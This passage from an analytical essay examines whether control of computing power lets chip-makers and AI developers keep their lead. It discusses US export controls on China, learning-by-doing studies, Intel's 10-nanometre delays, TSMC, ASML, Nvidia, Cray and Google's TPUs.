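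A hundred H20s count as 15 H100-equivalents, but they can do about as much work as a hundred H100s when answering users' questions, a task that often depends on memory speed. China's total in H100-equivalents may therefore understate its capacity to run AI models.

Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. American authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report*. Assuming each H100-equivalent costs $25,000, Epoch AI's median estimate comes to about $16 billion and its low estimate to about $7 billion. The prosecutions are consistent with either estimate, because nobody knows what share of smugglers the authorities catch.

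Renting was legal for most of this period, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced rules to restrict it. MeriTalk reports that exporters will need a licence for certain chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rules also require licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

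Under another part of the rules, chip factories can no longer rely on what a customer says about a design's performance. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes how this affected 16- and 14-nanometre chips, which have been in production for about ten years and are used in phones, televisions and cars. All these measures are too recent to have shown up in any figures for Chinese compute.

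### Do the controls widen the gap or speed up substitution?

The argument that the gap widens every year starts with chipmaking machines. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. Meanwhile, TSMC and its customers keep moving to better processes. Even if export limits stay the same, the best chip China may buy also falls further behind the best chip on the market over time.

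How fast the gap widens depends on how fast China's supply of compute grows. The table starts with the United States having six times as much compute as China and assumes that American compute grows 2.5x a year.

| Yearly growth of Chinese compute | Lead ratio after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 10 | 28 |
| 2x | 7.5 | 12 |
| 2.5x | 6 | 6 |
| 3x | 5 | 3.5 |

Even if China doubled its compute every year, which would be very hard under sanctions, the ratio of US to Chinese compute could still double in three years.

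Those who think the controls backfire point to what Chinese companies have built since losing access to foreign suppliers. Before the controls, a Chinese AI developer had little reason to buy a slower Chinese chip with unfamiliar software. Now Huawei and other Chinese chip-makers have customers who can't easily go elsewhere, and their purchases fund better chips. The new rules for factories could have the same effect on simpler chips if Chinese designers move their orders from TSMC to SMIC. LineShine, whose development began in 2023, is a good example of Chinese suppliers replacing foreign ones, provided that SMIC made its processors.

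Good design can also make up for part of an older process. *Defying Moore*, a modelling study, estimates how much an AI chip gains from smaller transistors alone. For language models, it assumes that 64% of the running time goes to heavy calculation, 26% to moving data to and from memory, and 10% to work that has to wait for earlier results. Going from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one makes the calculation 14.5 times faster and, in one of the cases it considers, the waiting about 2.6 times faster. It does nothing for the memory. By Amdahl's law, the speedup is

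1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Moving from a 7-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one gives a gain of only 1.45 times. If that is right, Huawei loses much less by using SMIC's older process than the process names suggest.

However, the model gives both chips equally fast memory, which Chinese chip-makers have trouble getting. It also compares individual chips, leaving out how many a factory can make. The study's own 12-nanometre design, which beats the H100 in the model, has only been simulated. Nvidia could also adopt any design idea that works and manufacture it on a better process.

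China also hasn't fully replaced American chipmaking equipment with its own. Fortune (2024) cites unnamed people who said that SMIC had used American equipment, some of it from Lam Research, to make Huawei's 7-nanometre chip. China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022, so some of the progress since then would have happened anyway.

The two arguments are compatible. Chinese companies can make far more of their own AI chips than they could in 2022 and still fall further behind if their rivals improve faster. That seems to have happened so far with the best individual chips. The evidence doesn't show which way the ratio has moved for total compute, and the direction could depend more on American export licences than on what Chinese factories do.

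Chinese AI models have stayed much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. If compute grows 2.5x a year, a sixfold gap equals about two years of growth, but Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers can learn from the leaders, as DeepSeek did, and can rent chips abroad. They also don't need six times as much compute to match one American developer, because American compute is divided among several competing companies.

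### Why these records can't isolate the effect of compute

A fair test would take two countries with similar factories, engineers and money, only one of which had a lot of computing power, and compare the quality of the chips they made ten years later. Neither the TOP500 nor the export controls provide anything close to that comparison.

The ranking mostly reflects what governments were willing to buy, and its leading machines have been used for weapons, weather and science. American export controls cut SMIC off from the best manufacturing equipment in the same years that they cut Chinese AI developers off from the best chips. If Chinese chips improve slowly, the lack of lithography machines is enough to explain it, so the slow improvement wouldn't show whether having less compute had a large effect or none.

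That effect was also probably small until recently, because the controls mainly restrict AI accelerators and equipment for supercomputers. Engineers, including Intel's, do most chip design on ordinary servers, which China can still buy or build in large numbers. Huawei's designers may have had nearly as much computing power for simulation and checking as they wanted. The shortage of accelerators would affect them mainly if AI took over a substantial part of the design work.

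## Have companies with the best chips and factories kept their lead?

Chip manufacturers get better at making chips with every wafer they process. A company with an early lead in manufacturing might therefore stay ahead even if its computers didn't help. Buying a record-breaking supercomputer doesn't provide this practice, so a country can own one without getting any better at making chips.

### What a factory learns from its own wafers

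When a factory starts making a new chip, as few as 10% of the chips it produces may work. As its engineers gain experience, that share can rise above 90%. Economists call this learning by doing. A wafer costs about the same to process throughout, so a rise from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

The best-known measurement comes from Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), which used quarterly data on 32 companies that sold DRAM, a computer's working memory, between 1974 and 1992. The data included prices and shipments for seven generations of chips, but not production costs. Irwin and Klenow inferred the costs from a model of competition in which companies with a larger market share charge a larger markup, and companies accept lower profits early on to gain experience.

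On average, costs fell by 20% each time a company's experience doubled, or w = 0.32 in Wright's law. Estimates for individual generations ranged from 10% to 27%. Many people had assumed 28%, a figure that Irwin and Klenow traced to a 1974 magazine article and a government study that compared only prices and output.

Irwin and Klenow measured a company's experience as its own past output plus a fraction of everyone else's. They estimated this fraction at about 0.3, so a company learned roughly three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. Companies learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

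Suppose a leader has made 4 million chips and its only rival has made 1 million. If neither learned from the other, the rival's costs would be 56% higher than the leader's. If each company instead learns 30% as much from the other's chips as from its own, the leader has the equivalent of 4.3 million chips' experience and the rival has 2.2 million, so the rival's costs are only 24% higher.

For a lead to compound, experience with one generation also has to help with the next. Irwin and Klenow found only weak evidence of this, in two of the seven generations. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) studied a different type of memory chip and found that learning carried over widely.

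A more recent study, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), covers the kinds of chips that contract manufacturers make. It uses 17,089 survey responses from companies that bought wafers between 2004 and 2019. Its estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience.

| What counts as a manufacturer's experience | Fall in cost per doubling | 95% confidence interval |
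|---|---|---|
| Its own output with the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output with other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output with the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

In the last version, a wafer the manufacturer made with another technology counts 18% as much as one made with the same technology, and a wafer from another country counts 14% as much. A leader therefore keeps some of its advantage in the next generation, but its followers also learn from it.

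The survey records only the country where a wafer came from, so Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single manufacturer. They also infer the learning across borders mainly from the low prices at which followers entered the market. Early government subsidies could also explain those low prices, and the researchers can't rule this out.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes learning by doing to deliberate work on raising yields, not to production volume alone. None of these studies measured how much computers help with that work.

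### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel led the industry in manufacturing for many years. Between 1999 and 2011, it started production on a new process every two years, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). The next process, 14-nanometre, took three years, and the 10-nanometre process took another five.

Process names such as "7-nanometre" no longer correspond to any particular length on the chip. Intel's 10-nanometre process packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometre process, so the appropriate comparison is between those two. The table combines dates from Shilov, Intel (2018), Intel (2020) and TSMC.

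| Date | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Postpones 10 nm from 2016 to 2017 | – |
| April 2018 | Postpones volume production of 10 nm to 2019 | Announces volume production of 7 nm |
| August 2019 | 10 nm chips reach laptops | Already making 7 nm chips for many customers |
| July 2020 | 7 nm yields are a year behind target | Starts volume production of 5 nm that year |
| 2022 | – | Starts volume production of 3 nm |
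| 2025 | First product on 18A, its newest process | Starts volume production of 2 nm |

eWeek's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* reported that after the first delay to Intel's 10-nanometre process, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, still expected to keep "roughly the same leadership position". Less than three years later, Intel postponed the process again, about a week after TSMC announced its 7-nanometre production.

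The main cause of the delay was low yield. MacSurfer reports that Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without extreme ultraviolet light. Like SMIC later, Intel had to print the finest features in several passes, in some cases four to six.

A made-up example shows why this hurts yields. Suppose each exposure ruins 2% of the dies and a chip has ten difficult layers. With one exposure per layer, 82% of the dies survive (0.98^10). With six exposures per layer, only 30% do (0.98^60).

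The lack of extreme ultraviolet light can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process didn't use it either. TSMC reached 7 nanometres in two smaller steps, with a 10-nanometre process in between, while Intel attempted one large step. Bob Swan, Krzanich's successor, blamed Intel's ambition, saying that as the task got harder, "we set a more and more aggressive goal", according to IPS News' *Arm Macs and AMD rising*.

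The next process ran late as well. In July 2020 Swan said Intel might have to use "somebody else's" fabs (Pressman, 2020, *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*). By 2024 Intel was buying 3-nanometre wafers from TSMC. Calcalist's *Pat Gelsinger’s Intel vision*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, puts the price at $23,000 a wafer. TSMC had offered a discount of about 40%, but withdrew it after Swan's successor, Pat Gelsinger, publicly called Taiwan unstable.

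### What Intel's computers could not fix

Intel fell behind even though it had about a million processor cores for chip design. In January 2016, half a year after the first delay, Stettler and Krishnapura called supercomputing "an absolute necessity" for keeping Intel's leadership, but even if it was necessary, it wasn't enough to keep Intel ahead.

These simulations predicted how single transistors would behave, but Intel struggled to print billions of features on real wafers. Better predictions would have done little to fix that.

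Intel's engineers also had to wait for wafers to get data on defects and see whether a fix had worked. In a filing to investors, Intel says finding the cause of defects often takes a long time, partly because wafers move through the factory slowly. At about three full passes a year, ten rounds of fixes that each depended on the last would take more than three years.

This is good evidence that a large computing fleet isn't enough to keep a manufacturing lead, but much weaker evidence about how much computing helps. Nobody knows how late the process would have been if Intel had owned half as many servers. TSMC also hasn't published comparable figures for its design and process computing, so it isn't certain that Intel had more computers than TSMC.

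### TSMC

TSMC has stayed ahead since 2018, mainly because of its customers. MacRumors' *TSMC Ramps Up Production of 7nm Chips Ahead of 2018 iPhones* (2018) lists AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm among about 20 customers for the 7-nanometre process, with Apple's phone processor providing much of the early volume. By August 2020, TSMC had made more than a billion 7-nanometre chips for well over 100 products. When TSMC solved a problem for one customer, the solution could raise yields for the others.

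The income from these customers also paid for new factories. TSMC's spending on equipment and buildings rose from less than $15 billion in 2019 to $30 billion in 2021, and it planned to spend $40–44 billion in 2022 (TSMC, 2022). A smaller manufacturer would struggle to match this because it would have to recover the cost of a similar factory from fewer chips.

TSMC seems to have given up some profit to gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the typical price of a Taiwanese wafer would have been about 9% higher if manufacturers had ignored the effect of today's production on tomorrow's costs. This was the largest effect for any country they studied.

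TSMC's own computing power is unlikely to explain how it got ahead. Its best-documented gain from faster computing is the 20–50% improvement from calculating masks on GPUs, but it was still moving that software into production in October 2024, more than six years after overtaking Intel. TSMC surely used many ordinary computers before then, but so did Intel.

### ASML

ASML's lead is the strongest, since no other company sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon compete with it in older types of lithography but gave up on extreme ultraviolet. A new competitor would need specialised mirrors and lasers, suppliers who can make them, and years of experience with its machines running in chip factories.

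ASML's customers helped finance its lead. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together agreed to buy 23% of the company and to pay for some of its research. Intel contributed by far the most, but TSMC got ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines working in volume production in 2019, about four years before Intel did.

Knowledge also spreads from one manufacturer to another through ASML's machines. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that when TSMC and ASML improve a manufacturing step together, other manufacturers may later benefit through their own dealings with ASML.

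ASML uses computer simulation to develop its machines and sells software for computational lithography, so computing power contributes. But there are no public figures for how much it contributes, and Nikon and Canon could have bought the same kinds of computers.

### Nvidia

Nvidia designed its GPUs for video games, and sales to gamers funded the chips' development before AI became a large market. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its GPUs for other calculations. Researchers wrote AI programs with CUDA, which gave other researchers a reason to buy Nvidia chips. A rival now has to offer a good chip and persuade customers to adapt and retest programs that already work.

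Kahn (2024), in *Intel's years of missteps leave it fighting for survival*, reports that Intel tried to catch up by buying the AI chip start-ups Nervana for $350 million and Habana for $2 billion. Intel also developed a GPU that was expensive, needed three different manufacturing processes and couldn't match Nvidia's performance. In 2024 Intel expected $500 million in sales from Habana's latest chips, compared with tens of billions for Nvidia.

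According to Kahn, Intel had assumed that AI would continue to run on systems built around its ordinary processors. More computers wouldn't have corrected that assumption. Nvidia was much smaller than Intel when it began selling GPUs to AI researchers, and it presumably had fewer computers for designing chips. Nvidia's computing power may matter more now that it uses AI to help design chips, but no published comparison separates the effect of that power from the effects of the company's software, engineers and income.

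### How Cray lost to ordinary processors

The American company Cray Research sold the most famous supercomputers of the 1970s and 1980s. Its founder, Seymour Cray, designed the Cray-1, which came out in 1976 and was the fastest computer of its time. If having the fastest machines were enough to build the next ones, Cray Research would have been as well placed as any company to build them.

But Cray doesn't seem to have thought he needed a supercomputer to design computers. According to a well-known story, when he heard that Apple had bought a Cray to design its next Macintosh, he said he was using a Macintosh to design the next Cray.

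Like NEC after it, Cray had few customers to share the cost of developing its fast processors. If a processor costs $100 million to develop, the company has to recover $100,000 on each one if it sells 1,000, but only $10 on each if it sells 10 million. Makers of mass-produced processors could therefore spend far more on each new generation and still sell it cheaply.

By the 1990s, engineers could link thousands of these cheap processors into one machine. ASCI Red, which put the United States back at the top of the TOP500 in 1997, used Intel's Pentium Pro, a processor that also went into desktop computers. Seymour Cray had left Cray Research to start another company, which went bankrupt in 1995. Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research a year later.

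HPE, which bought Cray in 2019, still uses the Cray name for supercomputers. But these machines, including El Capitan, run on processors that AMD also adapts for ordinary data centres. Cray's skill in connecting and cooling large machines lasted much longer than its lead in processors.

### How selling chips helps rivals

A company that sells its best chips also sells them to its competitors. AMD's and Nvidia's engineers could design chips on servers with Intel processors, and Intel's engineers can now use Nvidia's GPUs.

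The earlier example of two builders shows how much this matters. The leader's technology started at 4 and the follower's at 1, with a loop strength of 2. When each builder used only its own computers, the lead ratio grew from 4 to 16 by the time the leader's technology reached 20.

Now suppose the follower designs its chips on computers it buys from the leader. With the same k, both builders add the same amount at every moment:

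dL/dt = dF/dt = kL²

Here L is the leader's level and F is the follower's. The gap stays at 3, so when the leader reaches 20, the follower reaches 17. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's has then fallen from 4 to less than 1.2, although the loop strength is still 2. In practice, the follower gets the chips a little later and the leader earns money from selling them, so the leader would keep more of its advantage than this.

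A company can overtake a rival even more directly by buying access to a better factory. AMD owns no fabs and had much less manufacturing experience than Intel. But in 2019 it began selling 7-nanometre desktop processors made by TSMC, the new manufacturing leader, while Intel's desktop processors still used its 14-nanometre process.

Customers can also become competitors. Calcalist reports that Google and Amazon increasingly designed their own chips while Intel was losing sales in data centres. Their engineers could do much of the design work on computers with Intel processors.

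### What a company would gain by keeping its best chips

Suppose a chip-maker with its own factories uses a tenth of its chips and sells the rest. If it stopped selling them, it would make only a tenth as many. At a learning rate of 20%, each chip would cost about 2.1 times as much as before (10^0.32), ignoring anything the company learns from others. It would also lose the income from nine tenths of its chips.

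In return, its designers would have faster computers than its rivals' designers. With computers twice as fast and an elasticity of 0.2, which already looked high for a design tool, the company's design work would go about 15% faster. At Yudkowsky's implied elasticity of 0.012, the gain would be less than 1%. This is clearly a bad trade for most chip-makers.

An AI developer has better reasons to keep its best chips. The budget shares of AI developers suggested that the elasticity of research effort to compute could be as high as two thirds, so doubling compute could raise research effort by up to 59%. A large developer could also use all the chips itself, so production wouldn't have to fall. If TSMC made them, it would also keep learning from other customers' wafers.

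Intel's history shows how a company can lose its lead. Intel long kept its best manufacturing processes for its own processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO Admits to and Details The Company's Three Biggest Mistakes* reports that Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's CEO, has argued this was a mistake. The policy worked while Intel sold enormous numbers of processors for personal computers. But Intel passed up the chance to make the iPhone's processor, and phones later gave TSMC the volume that Intel lacked.

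Intel has had difficulty opening its fabs to other companies. Customers hesitate to show their designs to a company that also sells its own chips (Fortune, 2024). Calcalist reports that no more than 20% of the chips passed Broadcom's early tests of Intel's 18A manufacturing process. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's management has acknowledged that it didn't design 18A for outside customers from the start.

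### Google and its TPUs

Google is the closest we have to a test of what happens when an AI developer keeps its best hardware to itself. It began using its first TPU in its own data centres in 2015 and didn't rent TPUs to other companies until 2018. In 2017 it reported that the first version ran trained neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors and GPUs it was compared with. Nvidia objected that its newer GPUs were much faster than the one in the comparison.

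This head start helped Google run its own services, and the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used TPUs. But Google trained its most important AI invention of the period, the transformer, on eight Nvidia GPUs, which anyone could buy. OpenAI later used Nvidia's chips to build ChatGPT, and Google spent the following months trying to catch up. Three years of exclusive access to TPUs didn't give Google a lasting lead in AI, although the first version was less useful for research because it couldn't train models.

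Google has also had a feedback loop in hardware for several generations, since AlphaChip uses Google's computers to lay out parts of new TPUs. But TPUs show no sign of pulling away from Nvidia's chips in speed, as they should have if the loop were strong. The TPUv7 of 2025 is only roughly level with Nvidia's B200 of 2024 in 8-bit operations per second. Peak speed isn't the only thing that matters, though, and Google may have preferred to make its chips cheaper or more efficient.

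Google no longer reserves its TPUs for its own use. In October 2025 Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, announced that it would use up to a million of them. Google presumably values the income more than whatever lead it would gain by refusing. This is only weak evidence that keeping the chips would give Google a small research advantage, because Google also owns part of Anthropic and benefits from its success.

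Google benefits most clearly from making its own chips by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue after production costs, so a company that could make an equally good chip at the same production cost would get up to four times as many for its money. Google's saving must be smaller, because it also pays for its own design work and for Broadcom's help, but it could easily be worth more than a somewhat faster design process.
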